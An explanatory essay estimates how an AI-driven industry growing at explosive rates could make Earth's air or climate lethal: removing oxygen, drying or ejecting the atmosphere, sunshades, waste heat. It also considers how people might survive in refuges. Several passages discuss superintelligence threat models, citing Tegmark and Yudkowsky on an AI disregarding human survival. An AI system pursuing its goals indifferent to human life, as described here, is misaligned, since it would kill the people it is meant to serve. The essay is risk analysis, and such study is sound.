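Air resistance accounts for only about 0.1 km/s of the roughly 9.4 km/s total change in speed a rocket needs to reach low orbit, because the rocket is still slow when it passes through the thickest air. But the air rules out a much cheaper kind of launch. On an airless Earth, a magnetic track could launch cargo straight into orbit at 7.8 km/s, whereas in the present atmosphere anything leaving the ground at that speed would burn like a meteor. At 100 times the acceleration of gravity, the track would be 31 km long, and each kilogram would need about 8.5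 kilowatt-hours.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that machines might change the air on purpose appears mainly in interviews, opinion pieces and internet forums. The clearest version is in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on the dangers of AI. He suggests in a single sentence, without numbers, that a superintelligence might remove the oxygen "to reduce metallic corrosion". In the next sentence he says that people are much more likely to die of a side effect they could not have predicted. He offers the oxygen example as an illustration rather than a forecast.

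Forum discussions go into more detail but often mix up very different tasks, such as removing the oxygen gas from the air and removing every oxygen atom from the Earth. The first is far easier, since nearly all of Earth's oxygen atoms are in rock and water. *Removing an atmosphere from a previously-habitable world*, a fiction writer's question on a speculative science site, asks how an alien fleet might strip a planet of its air, since even antimatter bombs seem too slow.

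### What machines would lose

Air and water carry heat away from machines easily. Without them, machines can lose heat only by conduction into the ground or by infrared radiation. A black radiator at 60 °C emits about 700 W/m², so the reference industry would need 29 million square kilometres of radiators, nearly the area of Africa. They would all need a clear view of the sky, because radiators packed a few millimetres apart, as fan-cooled fins can be, would mostly heat each other.

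The atmosphere also shields machines on the ground from space debris and radiation. Tens of tonnes of dust and grit from space reach the Earth every day at 11 km/s or more, and nearly all of it burns up or slows down in the air. The ten tonnes of air above each square metre absorb most cosmic rays, which can flip bits in a chip and slowly damage it. About four metres of rock would absorb as much, so machines could go underground, but their solar panels would have to stay on the surface.

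Vacuum also causes mechanical trouble. Ordinary grease evaporates, and clean metal surfaces can weld together on contact because no oxide film forms between them. In 1991 the main antenna of NASA's Jupiter-bound Galileo probe failed to open, and engineers concluded that some of its pins had stuck after losing their lubricant. Spacecraft designers know how to avoid these problems, but doing so adds expense.

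Removing the air would also deprive industry of a raw material. Air supplies nitrogen for ammonia, oxygen for steelworks and argon for welding, and it is available everywhere without a pipeline. An owner who wanted these gases in space might take them from Earth's air, although the atmosphere of Venus, which is uninhabited, has nearly three times as much nitrogen.

The table sets out four ways of drying or removing the air. The times assume that the reference industry does nothing else.

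| Method | Energy (joules) | Time at full output | When most people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the sea with a millimetre of plastic | 2.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 16 days | Within a year or two, from hunger |
| Extracting all the oxygen | 9.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 18 months | After about 8 months, from lack of oxygen |
| Throwing all the air into space | 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 510 years | Within decades, from waste heat |
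| Freezing the air behind a sunshade | 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Under a day, then centuries of cooling | Within the first year, from hunger and cold |

### Drying

The air holds so little water that drying it once would be easy. Keeping it dry is the difficulty. About 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> kg of water evaporates each year, mostly from the sea, which is enough to replace all the vapour in the air every nine days. The heat that this water carries up with it comes to

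5 × 10<sup>17</sup> kg × 2.5 × 10<sup>6</sup> J/kg ÷ 3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup> s ≈ 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> W,

or twice the power of the reference industry.

A dehumidifier moves heat instead of making it, so it uses less energy than the water vapor releases as it condenses. A good household model needs about 1.4 megajoules per kilogram of water. Catching all the world's evaporation at that efficiency would take 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules a year, slightly more than the reference industry uses. It would take even more at first, because evaporation increases the further the air is from saturation. Air over the sea is typically about 80% saturated, so perfectly dry air would initially draw up to five times as much water from a sea of the same temperature.

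Keeping water from evaporating off the oceans would be far easier than removing it from the air. A sheet of plastic a millimetre thick over all the oceans would weigh 340 billion tonnes. Making that much plastic would take about 850 years at the present rate, but only ten months at a thousand times that rate. Storms would tear a plain sheet, so the cover would have to be stronger or made of small floating pieces. In 2015 Los Angeles finished covering a reservoir with 96 million plastic balls, partly to save water.

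An industry might dry the air as a side effect of generating electricity. Solar panels on Earth's surface could run the reference industry only if they covered most of the sea as well as the land. Floating panels block evaporation much as plastic balls do, so the air would dry out. This seems a more likely cause of a dry planet than a deliberate effort to prevent rust.

People can breathe very dry air, as crews do all winter at the South Pole and airline passengers do for hours at a time, but crops would fail. About 110,000 cubic kilometres of rain and snow fall on land each year. About 40,000 cubic kilometres of this comes from the sea, and rivers return about the same amount. If the sea were covered, rivers would keep draining the land while much less rain replaced the water. Water stored in soil, lakes and snow would delay the damage, but most rain-fed fields would probably fail within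 a season or two. Fishing would fail too, because a cover that shut out light would starve the plankton.

Some people could survive for a long time. The sea would still be there under its cover, and desalination plants can make fresh water from it using about three kilowatt-hours a tonne. Growing one person's food in open fields takes roughly 1,000 tonnes of water a year, so desalinating that much would require a steady 350 watts per person. For eight billion people, that is about a seventh of the world's present energy use, not counting the energy needed to pump the water inland. Sealed greenhouses would need far less water, since they can catch and reuse what the plants give off.

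Drying would also cool the planet, since water vapour and clouds account for about three-quarters of the greenhouse effect. Clouds also reflect sunlight, so without them the Earth would absorb about 287 W/m² instead of 240. If the remaining greenhouse gases held back about 40 W/m², the surface would average around 2 °C, compared with 15 °C now. The reference industry's waste heat would raise that to about 10 °C. These are rough figures for a planet with a uniform temperature, and they leave out the colour of whatever covered the sea. They still suggest that a dry Earth could absorb an amount of waste heat that would bring a wet one close to a runaway greenhouse or trigger one.

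Freezing the sea would also dry the air, because ice at −40 °C gives off less than a hundredth as much vapour as water at 15 °C. But making the planet that cold would require a sunshade, and an industry that had one would also have more drastic options.

### Taking out the oxygen

Steelworks already buy oxygen by the thousand tonnes. Suppliers cool air until it liquefies and then separate the gases by their boiling points, −183 °C for oxygen and −196 °C for nitrogen. A large modern plant uses about 0.8 megajoules for each kilogram of oxygen. All the oxygen in the air would therefore take

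1.19 × 10<sup>18</sup> kg × 8 × 10<sup>5</sup> J/kg ≈ 9.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> J,

about 18 months of the reference industry's output. The true figure would be higher, because a plant has to process more and more air for each kilogram as the oxygen gets scarcer. Better plants could offset some of this, since the theoretical minimum is about a quarter of what they use now.

After about eight months, when 45% of the oxygen was gone, the coast would be as short of it as La Rinconada. People on the high plateaus would already have had to leave or die. Unlike burning, extraction adds no carbon dioxide to the air, and in eight months the waste heat would warm the sea's surface by only about 3 °C, so this is one of the few cases in which people would suffocate. The owners would still have much of their rust problem at that point. Most of the benefit would come after the deaths, because steel still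 corrodes in damp air with half the oxygen, though more slowly.

Storing the oxygen would be harder than separating it from the air. As a liquid, 45% of the atmosphere's oxygen would fill 460,000 cubic kilometres. Holding that much in tanks 100 metres deep would take an area slightly larger than the European Union, and holding all of it would take an area larger than Canada. The oxygen would have to stay below −183 °C. If the refrigeration failed, it would boil off and the air would recover, though too late for people who had already died. This method is therefore the most reversible of the four.

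Permanent disposal would take longer. Reacting 45% of the oxygen with rock would take at least a decade of full output, and throwing that oxygen into space would take about 50 years. Plans for remaking Venus have included importing hydrogen, which would also work on Earth. Combining 45% of the oxygen with hydrogen would make enough water to raise the sea by about 1.6 metres. The hydrogen would have to come from another planet, since splitting water on Earth to get it would release as much oxygen as the hydrogen later consumed.

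### Throwing the air into space

Anything that leaves the Earth for good has to reach 11.2 km/s, which takes 62.5 megajoules per kilogram. Removing the whole atmosphere would take 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules, or 510 years of the reference industry's output. Over that time, the industry would have to launch 320,000 tonnes of air every second. Freezing the air into blocks or bottling it as a liquid would add only a few percent to the energy.

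After 230 years, 45% of the air would be gone, and people on the coast would be breathing air as thin as La Rinconada's. After about 480 years, the pressure would fall to the Armstrong limit, where water boils at body temperature.

Those dates assume that all the industry's energy leaves with the air. If half of it stayed behind as heat, removing the air would take twice as long, and the nearly 20 W/m² of heat would warm the planet by about 16 °C in the long run. The heat would make most inhabited places deadly within decades, while the air was still thick enough to breathe almost everywhere. Basing the industry on the Moon or in orbit would not help much, because it would still have to lift the air off the Earth.

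Asteroid impacts would be an inefficient way to remove air. Unless it melts the planet, an impact can blow away at most about the air above the horizon as seen from the crater, which is less than a thousandth of the total. Removing 45% of the atmosphere would take roughly 900 impacts that each removed this maximum, and the first would darken the sky enough to end most farming.

The sea would prevent a vacuum in any case. Once the pressure fell to about 17 hPa, water at 15 °C would begin to boil, and the vapour would replace some of the air the machines had removed. The oceans weigh about 270 times as much as the atmosphere, so lifting them as well would take 140,000 years. An owner who wanted a vacuum would have to cover or freeze the sea.

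### Freezing the air where it is

Planners who want to make Venus habitable would also have to get rid of an atmosphere, and some would do it by blocking the Sun. In 1991 Paul Birch, a British scientist, published a plan to shade Venus until its carbon dioxide rained out and froze, which he thought might take about two centuries. The Space Review describes a shade 15,000 km wide that would turn the gas into an ocean or a layer of dry ice at temperatures like Antarctica's. *The terraforming of Venus* (1987) presents a much slower plan, which allows 16,500 years partly because it includes speeding up the planet's rotation.

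The plan would work poorly on Earth. The Space Review notes that nitrogen would remain in the air of a shaded Venus, and Earth's air is mostly nitrogen. At normal pressure, air begins to liquefy only at about −191 °C. The sunshade would have to block more than 99% of the light. It would have to be about 27,000 km across to shade the Earth completely from the balance point 1.5 million km sunward. At 10 grams per square metre, it would weigh 5.6 billion tonnes. The reference industry could smelt that much aluminium in 16 hours. Launching it would take another five hours if the launchers wasted no energy, or ten days if they wasted 98%.

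After that, the machines would mostly have to wait. The air over land would cool by about 2 °C a day at first. The oceans would take close to a decade to reach freezing point, and then ice would form on the surface and slow the loss of heat from the water below. By a rough calculation of how fast heat would rise through the ice and the ground, the air would start to liquefy after 600 or 700 years, and nine-tenths of it would be liquid or solid only after several thousand. Covering the entire planet with three metres of foam, which the industry would need about six years to make, could cut the time before the air starts to liquefy to roughly a century.

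Nobody would be outdoors by then, because photosynthesis would have stopped on the first day, grain stocks would have run out within months, and the continents would be far below freezing. A few people might last much longer in shelters with nuclear or geothermal power, growing food under lamps.

The industry also could not keep the air frozen while running on the ground, because its waste heat alone would hold the surface at about −111 °C, far too warm for nitrogen to condense. To keep nine-tenths of the air frozen, an industry on the ground would have to use less than about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, which is about 20 times the world's energy use today and a fiftieth of the reference industry's. Freezing out the air therefore makes sense only to someone who has nearly finished using the Earth or who never cared about its surface.

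A shade might also appear for reasons unrelated to the air. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares now leads, argues that a superintelligence collecting the Sun's energy would not leave the Earth its share just because that share is small, less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Some reply that trade would protect us, since both sides can gain from it even when one is better at everything. Yudkowsky answers that this does not guarantee that people could use their sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than it could produce with the same sunlight.

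If he is right, the crops would die in the dark, but the air might not freeze. Collectors that surrounded the Sun inside the Earth's orbit would have to radiate their heat, and unless they directed it elsewhere, the Earth would receive about as much energy in infrared as it now receives in sunlight and would stay warm.

### A sealed room instead

Machines could get nearly all the benefits of different air by changing the air in one building. In 2018 Microsoft lowered a steel cylinder to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, with 864 servers inside and dry nitrogen in place of air. When engineers raised it two years later, the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar machines on land. Microsoft's *Project Natick* describes the machines on land as a control group, but the two groups differed in several ways. The engineers suspected that both the nitrogen and the absence of people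 bumping into things helped. The experiment could not separate the two effects, but neither required changing the air outside the cylinder.

Older methods cost even less. Steel hardly rusts when relative humidity stays below about 60%, so navies seal their mothballed ships and run dehumidifiers inside, and airlines park spare jets in deserts. Paint provides most of the remaining protection. The National Academies report that Americans spent $121 billion, or 1.38% of the country's output, on controlling corrosion in 1998. Nearly nine-tenths of that spending went to organic coatings. NACE International estimates that applying the best existing practice everywhere would save 15–35% of what corrosion now costs the world.

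The comparison can be pushed to an absurd size. Suppose machines roofed over all the land on Earth with a millimetre of steel and filled the space beneath, ten metres high, with nitrogen. The steel would take about 157 megajoules per square metre and the nitrogen about 9, which comes to 15 days of the reference industry's output for the whole hall. Extracting the oxygen from the atmosphere would take nearly 40 times as much energy, without counting the tanks. On these figures, changing the planet's air becomes the cheaper option only when the machines need floor space equal to eleven times the Earth's surface. If pillars, walls and leaks made the halls ten times as expensive, the two would break even at about the area of the Earth. (That hall would of course be a catastrophe for people too, since it would stand on all the farmland.)

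Some equipment, such as mines, ships, cables and solar panels, is hard to put indoors. If corrosion took 3.4% of the reference industry's energy, just as it costs 3.4% of economic output today, removing all the oxygen would take about 44 years to save as much energy as it used. Paint would be a better use of that energy. But removing the oxygen takes the same energy whatever the industry's size, while losses to rust grow with the amount of steel. An industry ten times as large would recover the energy in under five years, assuming it had somewhere to put the oxygen and could withstand the heat it produced.

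Whoever removed the oxygen would pay the full cost, while everyone else's steel would stop rusting for free. If many owners were competing, each would do better to paint its own machines and wait for another to act. A single controller would not have this reason to wait.

Industry could also place solar panels and launchers where air interferes less, rather than change the whole atmosphere. A panel in orbit that always faces the Sun receives about seven times as much sunlight as the average at ground level, with no need to clear the clouds. A magnetic launcher on the Moon would meet almost no air, and one on a high mountaintop on Earth would start above about half of the atmosphere.

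### Heat is the exception

An industry on Earth has to shed its waste heat, and while the air is wet, the planet can radiate no more than about 282 W/m². Blocking sunlight would let the industry release more heat within that limit, and for an industry of the reference size, a partial sunshade would use much less material than a cover for the sea. Shading stops working when waste heat alone reaches 282 W/m², which happens at 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts, about seven times what the reference industry uses. To grow beyond that on the ground, an industry would have to remove the water from the air.

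Shedding heat is a much stronger reason to remove the air than preventing rust, because paint can protect against rust but can't provide the same increase in cooling. Even so, the gain would be surprisingly small. An airless surface at 57 °C radiates about 670 W/m², only 2.4 times the limit for a wet planet. An industry that doubled every year would use up the extra capacity in about 15 months. It would then have to expand into space anyway, which it could have done without changing the air.

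## How soon industry could reach these limits, and who would survive

The world's energy use has doubled about every 45 years since 1800. At that pace, industry would take about 450 years to become as large as the reference industry. For any steady growth,

time = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target size ÷ present size),

where the logarithm is the number of doublings between the two sizes. Growing 1,000-fold takes ten doublings. That means 200 years if each doubling takes 20 years, ten years if each takes a year, and ten months if each takes a month.

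When industry would reach these limits depends mostly on its doubling time, and estimates for an economy transformed by AI range from ten days to 28 years. The exact level of each limit matters much less, because an industry that keeps doubling soon makes up any difference. Nachtrieb and Smith find, for instance, that uncertainty about the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium does not affect their conclusions.

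### The case for fast growth

Today, a company that builds a new factory has to find people to work in it. If machines could do every job, factories could make their own workers, and most output could go into building more factories. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect this to happen in three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers through phones and cameras, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, nanotechnology provides machines that build things and are small enough to copy themselves faster.

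Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of the robot population in two ways. The first uses American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they take about two years to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second uses a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000. Working day and night, it could do $240,000 worth of labour a year and so earn back its cost in five months. After allowing for the cost of building new factories in a hurry and the savings on human engineers, this also comes to about a year. They describe the work as a rough note, and at one point it gives the first doubling time as a few years.

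They expect later doublings to be quicker, because manufacturers find cheaper methods as they make more of something. They think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Starting from a doubling time of one year, ten doublings would then take two to six years. If this trend continued, doubling times would fall to hours or, at the optimistic end, less than a second, so it cannot continue forever. They use animals to estimate a speed limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

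Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar starting figure from far more detailed data in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A steelworks needs ore and electricity, a machine factory needs steel, and whoever builds the next steelworks needs machines. Binder combined these purchases for 398 industries with data on the equipment each one uses and how fast it wears out. He then calculated how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if robots did all the work and nobody consumed anything.

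Such an economy doubles in 1.2 years at today's working hours, or in about 11 months if factories run around the clock. Poorer ores, costlier energy and construction delays bring the doubling time back to 1.2 years. If part of the output goes to consumption, doubling takes about 2.2 years. These estimates all assume present technology. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder drops the offices and driver's cabs that only people need, adds cheap short-lived equipment, and borrows methods from as far back as 1947 that used more labour and less machinery. Doubling then takes four to eight months.

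The first doubling would be the slowest, because an economy geared toward making things like restaurant meals and houses has too few machine-tool factories. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy production would take four to five years to double once and about half as long to double again. If the remaining eight doublings took 1.2 years each, industry would reach the reference size about 16 years after robots could do everything. Binder thinks each doubling without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one, which would raise the total to nearly 23 years.

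### What could slow it down

A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory cannot double in less time than its panels take to generate the energy used to make them. Today's panels take roughly a year. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a much flimsier panel, a plastic film under a tenth of a millimetre thick that has to last only one year. He finds that a power supply built from these panels could double in ten days to a month, although the design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

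Film that spread this fast would soon run out of land, since panels covering all of the world's land would supply only about a third of the reference industry's power. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts Earth's solar potential at about 3,000 times the economy's present energy capture. Given the average sunlight at the surface, capturing that much would require covering the whole planet, including the oceans, with panels about 64% efficient. The last doubling or two before the reference size would probably need nuclear power or power from space, and Binder expects large nuclear plants to take longer to build.

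Raw materials seem to be a weaker constraint on growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, so metals could become several times as expensive to extract without slowing growth much. Oil is the exception, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of it. Computer chips are harder to judge. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that chip factories would be the main bottleneck, and Binder accepts that chips and robots need longer supply chains than bulk materials and could slow growth more.

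*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how quickly manufacturers with human managers and workers could increase output. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière do not trust the trend because it started from such a small base. Production of robotic arms, a mature industry, was doubling every eight years. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and over two years in most Western countries, and existing suppliers of precision gears could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think humanoid production could plausibly reach 5–10 million a year by the end of 2030. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold in a year during the Second World War, which shows that output of a single product can double in months.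 However, the country did this partly by converting car factories, and an entire economy cannot grow that way because there are no factories outside it to convert.

Permits could cause longer delays than construction. TD Economics reports that projects seeking to connect to PJM, the largest US power grid, waited more than three years on average for an agreement. Dourado argues in *Heretical thoughts on AI* that rules on land use, energy and transport have held back growth for decades and that better software does not remove them. Forethought, which interviewed Binder on its podcast, describes his result as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. That seems too strong. In Binder's own simple model of delays, if every new machine and building had to wait three years before use, an 11-month doubling time would stretch to about 2.2 years, though growth would still be extraordinarily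 fast.

The deepest disagreement is about tasks that machines cannot do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a chain of tasks in which unlimited output of most tasks cannot make up for a shortage in one. Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to American data since 1950, using ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industry had automated in each period. In the model, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, a doubling time of 28 years. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, modeled incomes become infinite around 2060. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that growth speeds up only after machines take over the vast majority of the tasks that limit output.

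Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to those tasks and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This is a good answer for the first few years, but 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings, so machines would have to be able to do the remaining tasks well before industry reached the reference size. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on a forum commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder's tables support a doubling time of one or two years for an economy that has automated all physical work, but they don't show when, or whether, any economy will do that.

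### The dangers side by side

The table lists the main ways of making the air or climate lethal. "By-product" means an activity grows a thousandfold along with energy use. "Full effort" means the reference industry does nothing else.

| Lethal change | What it takes | Time at the reference scale | When most deaths follow | Main cause of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C of warming from waste heat | 39 W/m² | Within a decade, as a by-product | As the temperature rises | Heat |
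| 8–13 °C of warming from fossil fuel | 5,000–10,000 billion tonnes of carbon | 6–12 months, as a by-product | Over decades | Heat and hunger |
| About 5 °C of warming from sulphur hexafluoride | 0.3 billion tonnes | 28 years, as a by-product | Over decades, and far from everyone | Hunger and heat |
| Carbon dioxide at 4% | 300,000 billion tonnes | 190 years as a by-product of cement | After the heat has killed most people | Poisoning |
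| Oxygen down by 45% | 530,000 billion tonnes removed | 8 months at full effort; 1,250 years as a by-product of fertiliser | As the oxygen falls | Suffocation |
| Carbon dioxide down to 150 ppm | 590 billion tonnes of carbon removed | 23 days at full effort; 2 years as a by-product of plastic | After a harvest or two | Hunger |
| Two-thirds of the ozone lost | 0.3 billion tonnes of chlorine | 6 months, if CFCs return | Several years after release | Hunger |
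| Soot in the stratosphere | 0.15 billion tonnes | A week's emissions, if they rose that high | Within two years | Hunger |
| Sea covered with plastic | 340 billion tonnes | 16 days at full effort | Within two years | Hunger |
| Sunlight blocked | A 5.6-billion-tonne shade | Days at full effort | Within a year | Hunger and cold |
| 45% of the air thrown into space | 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules | 230 years at full effort | Within decades | Heat |

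The five changes that kill mainly through hunger or cold require at most 590 billion tonnes of material, while poisoning or suffocating people requires hundreds of trillions. An industry is therefore much more likely to ruin harvests by accident than to make the air unbreathable.

### Twenty years of doubling

Suppose industry doubles every year from its present size, its wastes double with it, and nobody cleans anything up. At any moment, the total waste released since the growth began is about 1.44 times what industry would release in a year at the rate at that moment. Most of the damage therefore comes in the last year or two before a limit is reached. The table below applies this to the by-products above.

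| Year | Energy use compared with today's | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | Solar panels, if they supplied all the power, would cover a tenth of the land |
| 8.4 | 330 times | 5,000 billion tonnes of fossil carbon are gone, if the mix of fuels has not changed |
| 8.4 | 330 times | Enough CFCs are in the air to destroy two-thirds of the ozone over the next few years, if production restarted at its 1980s peak |
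| 10 | 1,000 times | Dust from mines could dim the direct sunlight by more than half |
| 10.1 | 1,100 times | Waste heat reaches the limit on what a wet planet can radiate |
| 10.2 | 1,170 times | Carbon dioxide falls to 150 ppm, if all plastic is made from air and no one burns fossil fuel |
| 11 | 2,300 times | The planet has warmed by 12 °C |
| 14 | 20,000 times | Leaks of sulphur hexafluoride reach 0.3 billion tonnes |
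| 17 | 130,000 times | Cement works bring carbon dioxide to 4% |
| 20 | 880,000 times | Fertiliser plants have used up 45% of the oxygen |

The rows cannot all happen together, since some assume fossil fuel and others assume none. The last three also could not happen on a planet where industry still worked. In year 20, the industry would give off more than 100 times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and its factories would be hot enough to glow.

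Heat is the only one of these problems that cleaner methods cannot prevent, as long as industry uses energy that would not otherwise reach the Earth's surface and nobody shades the planet. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* also describes waste heat as the physical limit that engineers would find hardest to get around. Davidson and Hadshar likewise treat heat as the reason energy would run out before materials, but they place the danger at producing significantly more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun. The danger begins well before that, at less than a fifth of the sunlight the planet absorbs. The brightening Sun will eventually have a similar effect even without industry. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) reviews models in which that takes about 1.5 billion years or longer.

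Several harms that depend on how the industry works could come first, and most of these would reach people through food. Panels covering a tenth of the land would take up almost as much space as the world's cropland does now. If they were built on farmland instead of desert, people could starve in year five, while the air was still healthy. Soot could also do harm before the heat does. At today's emissions per unit of energy, it would block over half the direct sunlight by the ninth year, but much of today's soot comes from wildfires and cooking stoves, which would not double every year.

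Burning the fossil fuel beforehand would bring the 12 °C mark forward by only about half a year, because waste heat would be growing so fast by then. The estimate includes only the top 100 metres of the sea, so the true date could be somewhat later. Land would warm sooner because it stores much less heat.

The order of events also depends on the doubling time. If industry doubled every 20 years, durable gases would have longer to build up and the sea would have longer to warm. CFCs would reach the same level when industry was only about 20 times its present size, and waste heat would cause 12 °C of warming at about 500 times. If industry doubled every month, it would pass the limit on outgoing radiation about four months before the sea's surface had warmed by 12 °C, so anyone relying on temperature to detect the danger would notice it too late.

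### Whether heat always comes before suffocation

When industry uses up oxygen by accident, heat makes Earth unlivable well before the loss of oxygen does. If carbon dug out of rock powered all the growth in the yearly scenario, the planet would pass 12 °C of warming before year 11 and carbon dioxide would reach 4% in year 12. Oxygen on the coast would not fall to La Rinconada's level until year 13. For the energy they involve, grinding basalt, oxidising pyrite and making nitrate use up oxygen no faster than burning carbon does.

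Lack of oxygen could kill most people before heat did if somebody extracted the oxygen deliberately, because the reference industry would need only eight months, too short a time for its waste heat to kill most people first. The machines could also avoid overheating the planet by shading it or doing most of their work in space. Carbon dioxide would then be the next danger if the industry burned carbon, and lack of oxygen would kill people first only if the industry captured that gas as well. Solar panels floating on the sea would also avoid most of the heat, but people would then starve as the rain failed.

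### People in cold and high places

In most of these cases, some people would outlive the rest because of where they live. People high in the mountains could survive 12 °C of global warming, but 19 °C would kill them too. If the industry kept doubling every year, warming would go from 12 °C to 19 °C in only eight months. If growth stopped at the reference size, mountain dwellers might gain about three years.

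Antarctica would stay cold for centuries, but only about 1,000 people spend the winter there, and they depend on food brought in by ship and aircraft. The Arctic has towns, fisheries and some farming. Its people would do better than most under a thin ozone layer but worse under soot, which would shorten an already short growing season. In 2022 the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared islands as refuges from a nuclear winter. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu ranked highest, mainly because they could keep feeding their own people. None of them would have an advantage if carbon dioxide fell to 50 ppm, because crops everywhere would grow in the same air.

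### How few people are enough

A small group of survivors can still die out later through accidents, inbreeding or a run of bad years. In 2007 ecologists combined estimates for 212 species and found that a population typically needs about 4,200 animals to be safe in the long run. Human populations have survived with far fewer. Nearly all of the roughly 240 people on Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, descend from 15 settlers, though they have unusually high rates of asthma. A 2018 study of crews for a starship found that 98 people might be enough for a voyage of thousands of years if they planned every birth.

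Those figures concern genes, but people in a sealed shelter would also need skills. The islanders of Tristan could fish and grow potatoes in the open air, so a broken machine was rarely fatal. People in a bunker would depend on pumps, seals, sensors and reactors, and would eventually have to make replacements. Nobody knows how many people it would take to keep such equipment running without outside help. The number is probably much larger than a few thousand, since making a computer chip now involves suppliers in dozens of countries.

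### Living in a sealed box

People have tested closed habitats for up to two years. Three volunteers spent 180 days in BIOS-3, a Soviet facility in Siberia, in 1972–73. They recycled nearly all their air and water but brought in some of their food. In 2017–18, eight Chinese students took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, in Beijing, over a total of 370 days. Both facilities drew their electricity from outside.

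The most instructive trial was Biosphere 2, a sealed 1.3-hectare greenhouse in Arizona that eight people entered in 1991. Over the next 16 months, the oxygen inside fell from 21% to about 14%. Microbes in the rich soil were using it up, and fresh concrete was absorbing the carbon dioxide they released, which kept plants from using it to replenish the oxygen. The crew became exhausted, and the managers pumped in more oxygen. A shelter in poisoned or airless surroundings would have to supply its own oxygen, which it could do by splitting water.

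Nuclear submarines already make their own oxygen and fresh water from seawater. Many carry enough reactor fuel for decades, so food usually limits a patrol to about three months. Alexey Turchin and Brian Green proposed in 2017 that converted submarines could serve as refuges. The deep sea would be an especially good refuge from heat, because it would stay near 4 °C for centuries after the surface became lethal. But a submarine carries only about 150 people, most of them men, and eventually must dock for repairs.

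Rock offers similar protection from the heat. Warmth from the surface takes around 300 years to spread 100 metres down, so people in a deep mine would notice little for several generations. They would still have to get rid of the heat from their own bodies and machines, which is harder when the air outside is hotter than the shelter.

### Food without sunlight

Stored food is enough for a short emergency. One person eats about 200 kg of dry food a year, so 10,000 tonnes, which would fit in a small cargo ship, would feed 5,000 people for ten years. That is longer than the soot would last after any of the modelled wars.

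For longer periods, people would have to make food from electricity. Growing crops under lamps turns only about 1% of the energy into food, so each person would need around 10 kilowatts. Bacteria that live on hydrogen turn perhaps 15% of the electricity into food, which lowers the need to about 700 watts per person. The Finnish company Solar Foods already makes a protein powder this way. A submarine's reactor could in principle feed about 3,000 people with crops, or more than 40,000 with bacteria, if it delivered 30 megawatts of electricity. However, nobody has lived mainly on such bacteria for years, and people would need other sources of fat and vitamins.

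The same method could feed eight billion people with about a quarter of the world's present energy use. Mushrooms grown on dead trees, sugar made from wood and protein made from natural gas could help too. After a sudden loss of sunlight, it would be hard to build the factories before grain stocks ran out. A slow decline in carbon dioxide or ozone would give people more time, and they could put much of their effort into greenhouses instead.

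### Disasters that end and disasters that do not

Most research on refuges assumes that people will come out again. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Beckstead examined how much purpose-built refuges would help humanity recover from a catastrophe. He concluded that they would matter only in a narrow range of disasters that kill nearly everyone outside, spare the people inside, and leave a world they can return to. Submarines, bunkers and remote communities already provide refuge in some of these cases.

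A temporary shelter would suit soot well, because even a very dark stratosphere clears within several years. An ozone layer damaged by CFCs could take one or two centuries to recover, but people could work outdoors during that time if they covered up. Sulphur hexafluoride would last for thousands of years. If an industry combined the air's oxygen with rock, plants would need millions of years to restore it. A shelter built to wait out either of these last two changes would be a permanent settlement, and its people would have to replace every part of it many times.

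Surviving in a shelter would be harder if industry were still growing, because conditions outside would move further and further from those the shelter was designed for. Cooling equipment built for air at 50 °C would fail at 90 °C. In the scenario where industry doubles every year, waste heat would rise from 39 to 310 W/m² within three years of the reference size, which is too little time to rebuild an underground town. The machines might also take over the rock, water or seabed that the shelter occupied. At that rate of growth, even people with decades of food and reactor fuel would depend on the industry stopping or leaving the Earth within a few years.

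## Whether an indifferent industry would stop in time

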